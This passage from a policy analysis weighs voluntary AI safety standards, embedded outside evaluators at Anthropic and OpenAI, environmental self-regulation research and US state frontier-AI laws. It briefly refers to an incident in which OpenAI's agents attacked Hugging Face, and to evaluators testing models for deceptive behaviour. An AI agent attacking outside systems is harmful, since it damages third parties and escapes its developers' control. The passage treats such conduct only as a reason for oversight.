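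On that description, the Forum resembles the chemical association's workshops more than the nuclear industry's inspectors. Workshops can be useful when safety is in a company's own interest. For instance, a developer already wants to protect its models from theft, so it will readily copy better security measures. It has much less reason to copy a rival's practice of delaying a launch until the tests are finished.

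Developers came closer to the nuclear approach in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that these "embedded" evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

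Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. The argument is still sound, because testing the finished model is too late to prevent an accident during training.

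The consulting firm Accenture became Anthropic's first partner on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

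A more independent team followed in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to staff from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

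METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. An "independent evaluator" can therefore be free to publish bad news or need the company's permission first.

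OpenAI took longer. Some weeks before it announced its programme, it fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to.

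*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire was to examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so its work, though useful, is closer to consulting than to outside examination.

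Apollo and Transluce published their terms, which allow a comparison with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they may examine | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and related records |
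| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Main limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

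### Whether OpenAI matched Anthropic

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described the non-profit's access as not comparable to that. Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

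OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Anthropic had also acknowledged that nobody had settled what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Assessors in OpenAI's pilot can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, though the pilot will look like a sensible first step if the broader assessment gives assessors much wider access.

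Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reached a similar judgement. He welcomed the programme because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he thought it fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord requires less, so a company that prefers to be judged by it is choosing a lower standard for itself.

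The order of events gives the self-policing view some support. Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's, more than two weeks before the accord existed. A developer that cared only about rewards or legal duties had no obvious reason to copy a rival so quickly. But Altman also had to restore confidence after the Hugging Face attack, and a matching promise was an easy way to start. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that by the time OpenAI named its assessors, it had signed the accord and California had sued it over dozens of incidents. Anthropic's example may better explain why OpenAI made the promise than why it carried out part of it.

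Unlike a company in the model, Anthropic let METR in without waiting to see whether OpenAI would keep its word, a month before OpenAI named its assessors. This was better for the public than making METR's access conditional on OpenAI's conduct, because withdrawing the access would have left outsiders knowing less about both companies. But it also meant OpenAI had little to lose, at least from Anthropic, by offering less.

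The evaluators improve on Responsible Care in one respect, because they can report what a developer withholds. Chemical companies graded themselves, so a company that did very little could look much like one that did a lot. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The evaluators' disclosures let outsiders see within days that the two developers had kept similar promises to different degrees.

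Evaluators still have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it hopes to return in 2027 with broader access, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Nuclear inspectors had less reason to be lenient, because a power company could not easily replace them with friendlier ones.

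The pledges also cover much less than the promise in the race model, because they commit Anthropic and OpenAI to letting evaluators observe them but not to taking precautions. Anthropic could train a model recklessly without breaking its pledge about evaluators, and if METR reported this, any consequences would depend on who read the report and what they could do about it. The nuclear institute could take its findings to an agency that could close a reactor, whereas Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

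## The view that companies volunteer only when a law is likely

A regulator backed the nuclear industry's inspectors, and some scholars think most voluntary standards that work have similar backing. In their view, a company accepts a standard it dislikes because it expects a worse law if it refuses. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews the research on this idea and notes that threats raise problems that financial incentives do not. For instance, a government may lack the votes to pass a law it has threatened, whereas it can usually pay a subsidy it has promised.

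### What a threat is worth

Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator who offers a polluter a voluntary agreement under the threat of a law in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). If accepting a standard removes the threat of a law, the company should accept any standard that costs no more than the probability of the law times what the law would cost the company.

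Suppose a pollution law would cost a company $100 million, and its managers put the chance of the law passing at 0.3. Refusing a voluntary standard would then cost the company $30 million on average, so it will accept one that costs up to that much. If an election lowers the chance to 0.05, the company will accept a standard that costs only up to $5 million, even though its pollution is just as harmful and its managers care about it just as much.

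The regulator makes a similar calculation. Suppose the law would cut pollution by 1,000 tonnes, at $100,000 a tonne. If it has a 0.3 chance of passing, the expected cut is 300 tonnes, so the regulator gains from any agreement that cuts more than that. A company that chooses its own methods can cut pollution for less, say $80,000 a tonne, so the $30 million it expects the law to cost would pay for 375 tonnes. Any agreement between 300 and 375 tonnes therefore leaves both sides better off. When the chance of a law is 0.05, the range is only 50 to 62.5 tonnes.

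This is roughly why Segerson and Miceli find that a single company and its regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both, while the amount of pollution the agreement removes depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may even achieve the best result for society, though not necessarily. But in the example, the best agreement on offer removes little more than a third of the pollution that the law would. A regulator who is sure the law has the votes to pass should choose the law, unless the agreement saves a great deal of money.

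The rule also applies only if accepting the standard removes the threat of a law completely. If accepting only lowers the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2, the company gains $10 million by accepting and should refuse a standard that costs more than that. If a legislature keeps drafting its bill after companies volunteer, they have less reason to volunteer next time.

A company may also be able to lower the chance of a law more cheaply by lobbying. If $10 million of lobbying would cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.05, the company can refuse the standard, lobby, and expect to lose a total of $15 million. It will then reject a $20 million standard that it would have accepted if it could not lobby. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) presents a model in which, for this sort of reason, the probability of the law is not fixed in advance. The telephone calls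 that preceded President Trump's decision not to sign the testing order in May 2026 would fit such a model if they influenced him.

An AI developer that dreads outside examiners will do more to avoid a law that would send them. The threat of compulsory audits could therefore persuade a secretive developer to accept a voluntary standard, but probably one with no examiners or with an auditor of its own choosing. Counting signatures would make the threat look successful, even though the developer had signed to keep outsiders away.

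### When each company hopes another will act

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company that does nothing can still avoid it if the others do enough. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units cut, so cutting 2 units costs a firm $4 and cutting 4 costs it $16.

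The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not make this cut themselves, it will tax emissions at $4 a unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units at a total cost of $4, pay $32 in tax on the other 8, and be left with $64. The table shows each firm's profit, with the first firm's listed first.

| | Second firm takes part | Second firm does not |
|---|---|---|
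| First firm takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| First firm does not | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If the second firm takes part, the first earns more by staying out. If the second stays out, the first earns more by cutting all 4 units alone ($84) than by paying the tax ($64). So one firm makes the whole cut. The regulator still gets its 16 units, but the cut costs $16 instead of the $8 it would have cost if the firms had shared it.

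A more ambitious target makes failure possible. If the regulator wants 12 units, a firm acting alone has to cut 8 units at a cost of $64. That leaves it with $36, the same as under the tax needed to reach that target. It then gains nothing by acting alone, and both firms may wait for the tax. Segerson and Miceli likewise conclude that free-riding can make an agreement among several companies less likely.

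Whole industries have nevertheless volunteered in response to real threats. Dawson and Segerson mention that German energy companies made voluntary agreements when their government threatened a carbon tax, and that Norwegian companies did so when their government threatened a packaging tax. They also cite a European survey that found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms where a trade association had made the agreement.

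Their example applies poorly to AI, where a careful developer cannot make up for a careless one. Suppose legislators therefore announce that they will drop a bill only if every developer signs. No developer can then leave the work to the others, because a single refusal would keep the bill under consideration and could subject them all to the law. But a developer that expects a rival to refuse has no reason to sign either, so sponsors would have to persuade all of them at about the same time.

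### Volunteering to prevent a law

In Segerson and Miceli's model, a regulator offers the agreement. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, argues that companies can also act before anyone makes them an offer, so that voters never demand a law. Lyon later explained the argument for a wider audience in the magazine *Regulation* (2003). By solving the most urgent part of a problem themselves, companies can convince politicians and the public that effort is better spent elsewhere than on the rest of it.

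Lyon thinks that volunteering to avoid a law is unlikely to harm the public, though it may sound like a trick on them. Citizens who want a law have to organise, raise money and fight a campaign. They can still do this if a company does too little, so the company has to offer enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $50 million to the people who live near a factory, and campaigning successfully for it would cost them $20 million. They would be $30 million better off. If the factory first makes improvements worth $30 million to them, the law would add only another $20 million, which is what the campaign would cost. They would gain nothing more by campaigning, so they don't campaign, and they end up with the same $30 million benefit. The factory saves the difference in cost between the improvements it made and those the law would have required.

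The residents lose out if they can't tell whether the improvements are real, because a factory can then prevent the campaign by convincing them it has made $30 million worth of improvements when it has made none. The chemical industry started Responsible Care partly to forestall regulation, and a former president of its trade association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate". But its members did not cut their toxic releases faster than other companies. If the programme helped to prevent a law, the people living near the plants may well have been worse off as a result.

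The residents can also lose if the chance to act passes. A campaign that would cost $20 million in the months after an accident might cost $40 million three years later, when newspapers have stopped covering it. The factory could then cut back its improvements until they were worth only $10 million, and the residents still wouldn't find a campaign worthwhile. Lyon's reassurance is therefore strongest where citizens can measure what a company does and organise at any time. AI fits the first condition poorly, because voters can't see most of a developer's precautions.

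Some companies volunteer to encourage regulation rather than prevent it. In 1988, after new evidence that its refrigerant chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont offered to stop making them by 1999. It was the world's largest producer, but its patents had expired and profits were low, and it had a long lead in developing substitutes. In June 1990, governments amended the treaty on these chemicals, the Montreal Protocol, to end production by 2000. Lyon writes that DuPont's offer got much of the credit for the stricter rules, and that DuPont gained more from them than any other company. The offer had shown governments, in a way that lobbying could not have, that a ban was affordable.

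DuPont's case is consistent with the view that companies volunteer when a law is likely, because the treaty already required production to fall by half. But it means a sponsor cannot assume that a volunteer wants to avoid regulation. An AI developer that has already built a good testing team might accept a demanding standard, hoping legislators will impose it on its rivals. The public would probably benefit if the tests were useful, but would mostly lose if they mainly kept smaller companies out of the market.

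### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme provides the best-documented evidence on whether the threat of a law leads companies to volunteer. It also shows how hard it is to tell which of the volunteers' actions a programme caused. In early 1991 the agency invited the 509 companies that released the largest amounts of the 17 targeted chemicals, and that July it invited another 4,534 (Innes and Sam, 2008, *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*).

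About one in eight of the invited firms joined, but they included many of the biggest polluters and accounted for 58.8 per cent of the targeted releases in 1990. Each had to file a plan for reducing its emissions, and more than 82 per cent named specific targets, but the agency could not enforce the plans or the targets.

The agency offered technical help and public recognition in return, though the recognition can't have been worth much, since Innes and Sam remark that even a researcher needed some effort to find out which companies had joined. Many of the companies had a better reason to pay attention. Coglianese and Nash point out that the agency had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals under the Clean Air Act before it launched the programme. By joining, a company could start cutting in its own way and at its own pace before binding rules arrived.

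*The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000) compared 33/50 with two programmes that covered pollution that was much less regulated. Green Lights encouraged companies to install efficient lighting, and WasteWi$e encouraged them to throw away less paper and packaging. Among 218 large American manufacturers, 56 per cent took part in 33/50, 31 per cent in Green Lights and 34 per cent in WasteWi$e. Firms with worse environmental records were more likely to join, but only where a programme dealt with highly regulated pollutants.

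That is what one would expect if companies were responding to regulators, but the programmes also differed in other ways. WasteWi$e, for example, was newer and less well known.

Innes and Sam looked more closely at who joined in a sample of 325 manufacturing firms. In the two years before the programme, 42 per cent of the firms that later joined had faced enforcement action over air pollution, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The joiners were also far larger, so regulators had more plants to inspect and more chances to find a violation. Even after adjusting for size and many other factors, Innes and Sam estimated that an earlier enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by 12 percentage points.

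Firms were also more likely to join in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation. This supports the argument that firms join to prevent laws, because citizens in those states could campaign more effectively. It might also mean that managers there cared more about pollution, or had neighbours who did. Innes and Sam found no sign that firms joined to win over green consumers, while Videras and Alberini thought publicity was an important part of the appeal.

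Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, membership in 33/50 had reduced the number of inspections at a facility by 37 per cent, although the agency had said that joining would not affect how it enforced the law. A second method, which looked only at whether a facility was inspected at all in a given year, gave a reduction of 26 per cent. Enforcement action against members was 44 per cent less likely. These estimates exclude inspections that members avoided simply because they polluted less.

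The figures depend on the statistical adjustments. Without them, the average number of inspections rose by about the same amount at members' and non-members' facilities. Innes and Sam think this is because inspectors were concentrating more on large firms in those years, so members would have had many more inspections if they had not joined. If they are right, members were unofficially rewarded with fewer inspections than they would otherwise have had, which was possible only because the agency could already inspect them. The threat that mattered most to members may then have been stricter enforcement of existing laws rather than a new law.

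Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the chemicals the programme targeted fell by more than 52 per cent, while other reported toxic releases fell by about 25 per cent. Members cut their releases by 59.3 per cent and non-members by 42.9 per cent. But the firms that joined may have been those already planning to clean up, and researchers have since disagreed about how much of the difference to credit to the programme.

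The first major study, by Khanna and Damon (1999), found that membership reduced toxic releases. Coglianese and Nash later reported that study's estimate as about 28 per cent over the first three years, while Innes and Sam reported it as less than 19 per cent. Innes and Sam themselves concluded that membership cut releases by more than 45 per cent of members' 1990 emissions, and that between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in the first year.

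Vidovic and Khanna (2007) disagreed. They argued that firms had made most of these reductions before the programme began, and that its apparent effect disappeared after accounting for changes over time that affected all firms. If so, companies would have joined to get credit for work they had already done. Innes and Sam also accounted for such changes and still found an effect. In their sample, firms that joined had cut their releases by 18.5 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while firms that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms joined to get credit for past reductions.

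Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that the programme's effect varied by industry. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out anyway under the Montreal Protocol. When she excluded those two, the benefits that earlier studies had found in the chemical industry disappeared. The two chemicals made up less than 15 per cent of all releases in 1988, so this result does not settle whether the programme worked in other industries. In the chemical industry, however, the voluntary programme had clearly been credited with reductions that the law required.

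These studies compare members with non-members, which limits what they can show about the threat of law. The planned air rules would have applied to both groups, so a company that expected them had the same reason to cut its releases whether or not it had joined. Cuts by non-members would make the programme look useless even if the threat had worked very well. The threat could explain the large reductions by non-members, but so could new technology or the publication of every company's toxic releases. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a summary published by Boston College, describes research that similarly found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation had a significant effect.

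### Keeping a promise made under threat

A threat may be better at getting a company to sign a commitment than at getting the company to keep it. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when those that had publicly committed to self-regulation went on to improve their compliance.

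The study separated two things that the phrase "threat of law" tends to combine: how closely regulators watched a facility and its competitors, and whether the facility faced an explicit threat of sanctions when it made its commitment. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments under heavy surveillance, but less likely if they had made them under an explicit threat. Those with a history of poor compliance were also less likely to follow through.

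Short and Toffel attribute the difference to motive. A manager who chooses to regulate her own plant may come to see compliance as part of running it properly, and regular inspections remind her of it. If she signs because a regulator has threatened the plant, she has what she wanted once the threat ends. Laboratory experiments have produced a similar finding, that people do less for someone who visibly distrusts them, but Short and Toffel's evidence comes from real plants.

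The threat may not have caused the bad results. Regulators presumably threaten the plants that worry them most, and those plants may have problems that no promise would fix. Short and Toffel's separate finding that plants with poor compliance records follow through less makes this explanation more plausible. Either way, a regulator who obtains a promise by threatening a plant should not expect the plant to keep it without follow-up.

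This weakens a simple version of the view, in which a bigger threat always produces better conduct. Segerson and Miceli's model is mostly unaffected, because they studied what companies would agree to and assumed that companies would keep their agreements. It also matters whom the government threatens. A bill covering a whole industry doesn't single anyone out, so it may cause less resentment than a letter to one plant about its violations.

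However, the finding makes 33/50 look more doubtful. The firms with the most to gain from joining were those that regulators had already pursued, and if they resembled Short and Toffel's poor compliers, they were also the least likely to keep their promises. The agency then seems to have inspected members less often, which removed some of the surveillance that helps companies follow through. A government that repeats this with AI developers could end up with the weakest oversight of the companies it had most reason to monitor.

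Experience outside the United States also suggests that the effect of a threat depends on whether officials can carry it out. Mexican regulators chose a voluntary programme to reduce pollution from leather tanneries because they lacked the means to make mandatory rules work. Coglianese and Nash report that the same weaknesses undermined the programme. Chile, which had a relatively strong regulatory system, did better with negotiated agreements in several industries. These agreements included clear deadlines, penalties and monitoring by trade associations.

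### The EU code after August 2026

The AI Act had already passed when companies signed the European code of practice, so signing could not prevent a law. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, one day after Bertuzzi reported the first list of signatories. The probability of a law in Segerson and Miceli's rule was therefore close to 1, and developers only had to decide how to comply.

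Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance. It can also lower the developer's fines, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The Commission can still act against a signatory that breaks the law.

The Commission decides whether a non-signatory's own way of complying is adequate. In its guidance, it suggested that non-signatories could compare their measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta may therefore still have to explain to the Commission how its methods compare with the code, even though it declined to sign.

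The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose fines, up to the same limit as for breaking the labelling rules. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

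A developer that dislikes examiners it cannot pick can refuse the code's outside evaluators, but it can be fined for refusing experts the Commission sends under the Act to evaluate its models. If signing the code makes the Commission less likely to send experts, even a secretive developer might reasonably prefer to sign.

A hypothetical example shows what signing the code might be worth. Suppose a developer sees a 10 per cent chance that the Commission will find it in breach and fine it €500 million, an expected loss of €50 million. If signing would halve the fine, it is worth €25 million, plus whatever the developer saves by not having to defend its own method. A developer whose lawyers think the code's extra duties will cost €60 million would probably decline. If the Commission never fines anybody, signing is worth almost nothing, and the careful companies that signed will have spent money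 on the extra duties for little return.

For the first year, the Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would work with them until its enforcement powers began. This leniency made it easier to sign early, but it also let companies sign and change very little for a year. A difference in how the Commission now treats Meta and the signatories would be the best evidence that refusing to sign has consequences. Meta did tell the Commission about its Muse agent before releasing it in Europe, which suggests that it does not think it can ignore the regulator.

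European signatures mostly support the view that law leads companies to sign. Mistral signed the general-purpose code but not the AI Pact, which had no legal effect, and Meta accepted the labelling code just before labelling became a legal duty. But more than 100 companies had joined the Pact without needing it for legal protection. Meta refused the general-purpose code, and xAI accepted only part of it, even though the law behind it was certain. A likely law seems to make companies deal with a regulator, but it does not determine how they choose to do so.

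The threat's credibility also depends on how willing the Commission is to fine American companies despite objections from Washington. A developer that expects the Commission to give way will think a fine less likely, and may decide that it does not need the code's protection.

### The changing threat in the United States

American governments have often turned to voluntary programmes after failing to pass something stronger. In early 1993, the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax to slow climate change, but it gave up by June in the face of fierce opposition. Later that year it announced a plan built on voluntary programmes and subsidies, including $200 million a year to encourage energy-efficient technology. Lyon takes this as typical of American officials, who he says tend to set up voluntary programmes when they have no law to threaten anyone with. He distinguishes these programmes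 from self-regulation, which industries tend to adopt when they fear a law.

The results fit the threat model. Coglianese and Nash report that one of these programmes, Climate Wise, seems to have affected its members for no more than a year or two. Studies of another climate programme, Climate Challenge, found that members and non-members reduced their emissions by similar amounts.

Lyon adds that programmes like these can make a law less likely. If companies believe that the government will offer them a friendly voluntary programme once a bill fails, they have more reason to spend money to defeat the bill. They also have less reason to restrain themselves in the meantime, since a subsidised programme may be coming. Offering a voluntary standard can therefore weaken the threat of a law, which would have made companies take the standard seriously.

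The threat of regulation for AI developers has risen and fallen in much the same way, but faster. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 meant to keep them until regulation arrived, which suggests they expected it. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and his own order of June 2026 created no mandatory licence.

The accord of September 2026 looks like the kind of standard companies would accept under a weak threat of legislation, since a company that saw only a 5 per cent chance of a federal law could have signed it without giving up much. Zuckerberg reportedly helped draft it, which also fits Lyon's account of companies that act early to shape what the government will ask of them.

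But the threat can also come from outside Congress. Illinois and California have passed their own laws, and the White House restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model without a new statute. A developer may sign a federal accord to stay on good terms with officials who can cause it trouble in other ways. It would still be responding to government power, but that threat would be much harder to estimate than the chance of a bill passing, and the developer might sign for the sake of the relationship without caring much what the accord required.

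The embedded evaluators are harder to explain on this view, because Anthropic gave METR's staff far more access than any American law seemed likely to demand. The attack on Hugging Face may have made regulation more likely, so that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to get ahead of it. But this explanation is too easy, because nobody recorded how likely the companies thought a law was before they made their promises. Without such a record, anyone who holds this view can treat every promise as proof that a law was threatened.

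Outsiders could check one of the model's predictions. If a company agreed to a $30 million standard when it saw a 30 per cent chance of a law, and the chance later falls to 5 per cent, the standard is no longer worth the money. Leaving publicly would be embarrassing, so the company is more likely to remain a signatory and spend less on keeping its promise. If the model is right, American developers probably became less careful about keeping their 2023 commitments after federal regulation began to look unlikely, especially the commitments that no outsider could check.

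## The view that only a legal duty reaches those who refuse

Voluntary standards don't bind developers that never sign, and those that signed for fear of a law can do less once the law looks unlikely. The most sceptical view is that neither threats nor rewards can solve this problem, because voluntary standards attract companies that were already fairly willing to be careful, while the danger may come from one that refuses. People who hold this view can accept that the signatories are sincere, but they doubt that sincerity is enough if a capable developer stays out.

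### The holdout argument

The argument begins with the fact that one developer's accident can harm everyone. Suppose each of six developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe if it is careful and a 10 per cent chance if it is careless, and that the risks are independent. If all six are careless, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 47 per cent. It falls to about 14 per cent if five accept a standard and become careful, and to about 6 per cent if all six do. So the sixth developer's carelessness accounts for more than half of the risk that remains after the other five have accepted the standard.

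A developer that refuses the standards can also skip long tests, launch first and take customers from the signatories. That gives the signatories a reason to shorten their own tests.

A sponsor could offer the holdout a reward for signing, but it cannot be sure that any reward will exceed what the holdout gains by refusing. That gain can grow as others sign. In the earlier example of five developers, from the race model of Han and colleagues, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the whole prize is worth 1 when won at the safe speed, a developer gains 0.12 by being unsafe when the other four are unsafe. When the other four are safe, it gets 0.6 by being unsafe and 0.2 by being safe, a gain of 0.4. The reward needed to win over the last developer is therefore more than three times as large when the others are safe as when they are unsafe. Outsiders also don't know how much the developer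 thinks the prize is worth. If its directors expect a trillion dollars, the reward has to be about $400 billion.

A legal duty avoids this bidding because it doesn't need the developer's consent. But the same example shows voluntary standards could do a lot of good, since the first five signatures removed most of the risk, assuming those five developers would otherwise have been careless.

Developers that refuse voluntary standards are also not necessarily the careless ones. Some American factories with clean records declined to join environmental programmes, and OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, had accepted nearly every standard it was offered. These cases are a reason not to look for danger mainly among those who refuse, but they do not weaken the case for legal duties, which would bind signatories as well.

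### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind frontier developers whether or not they agree, as the AI Act does in Europe. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Meta could decline the European code, but these laws would apply to it if it trained a model of that size.

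California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", much like the frontier safety policies some developers already had. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Under the law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

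SB 53 prescribes the topics a developer's policy must cover but mostly leaves the content to the developer. Once the developer publishes its policy, the state's Attorney General can sue the developer for not following it.

Legislators gave a reason close to the holdout argument. They found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats the finding almost word for word.

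| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Enacted September 2025 | In force from January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Can the state enforce a developer's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside examination | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | Independent audit every year |
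| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Making a promise enforceable gives a developer a reason to promise less. The Attorney General can easily tell whether a developer kept a promise to have two outside teams test a model's safeguards before release, but almost anything might count as applying "appropriate safeguards". A developer can also weaken its framework fairly easily, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

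Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original law in December 2025 but objected that its broad duties lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments then brought the law into line with California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

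Only Illinois requires outside examination (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not require them.

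The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed (the text approved by a legislative chamber), sets the terms of the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

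Illinois also reduced some of the risks that lead companies to refuse audits. A developer worried about trade secrets can require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. The public cannot use the state's freedom of information law to get the unredacted report, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A voluntary standard could offer similar protection, but a developer could still refuse it.

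The auditor reports only on whether the developer has followed its own framework and the law's publication rules, and on how well its internal controls work. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Developers also choose their own auditors, as they do under the White House accord.

The penalties look small for companies of this size. If a developer refused to hire an auditor for five years and the Attorney General counted one violation a year, it would owe at most $13 million. Even for the smallest company the audit duty covers, that is about half a per cent of its revenue over the period. A developer that feared an audit enough might rather pay. But it would be openly breaking the law, which its customers, insurers and directors might find much harder to accept than the fine. The law's effect probably depends more on this reaction than on the fine.

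The revenue threshold leaves a more serious gap. A company that builds a frontier model but sells almost nothing, as Safe Superintelligence Inc. might, would escape the framework and audit duties unless it had a high-revenue affiliate, though it would still have to report serious incidents. Such a company is also among the hardest to influence with rewards, so under the holdout argument it is the kind of developer that most needs to be bound by law.

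### Developers that ask for legal duties

Some developers want binding rules. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, while the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to a later California Assembly analysis. Three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

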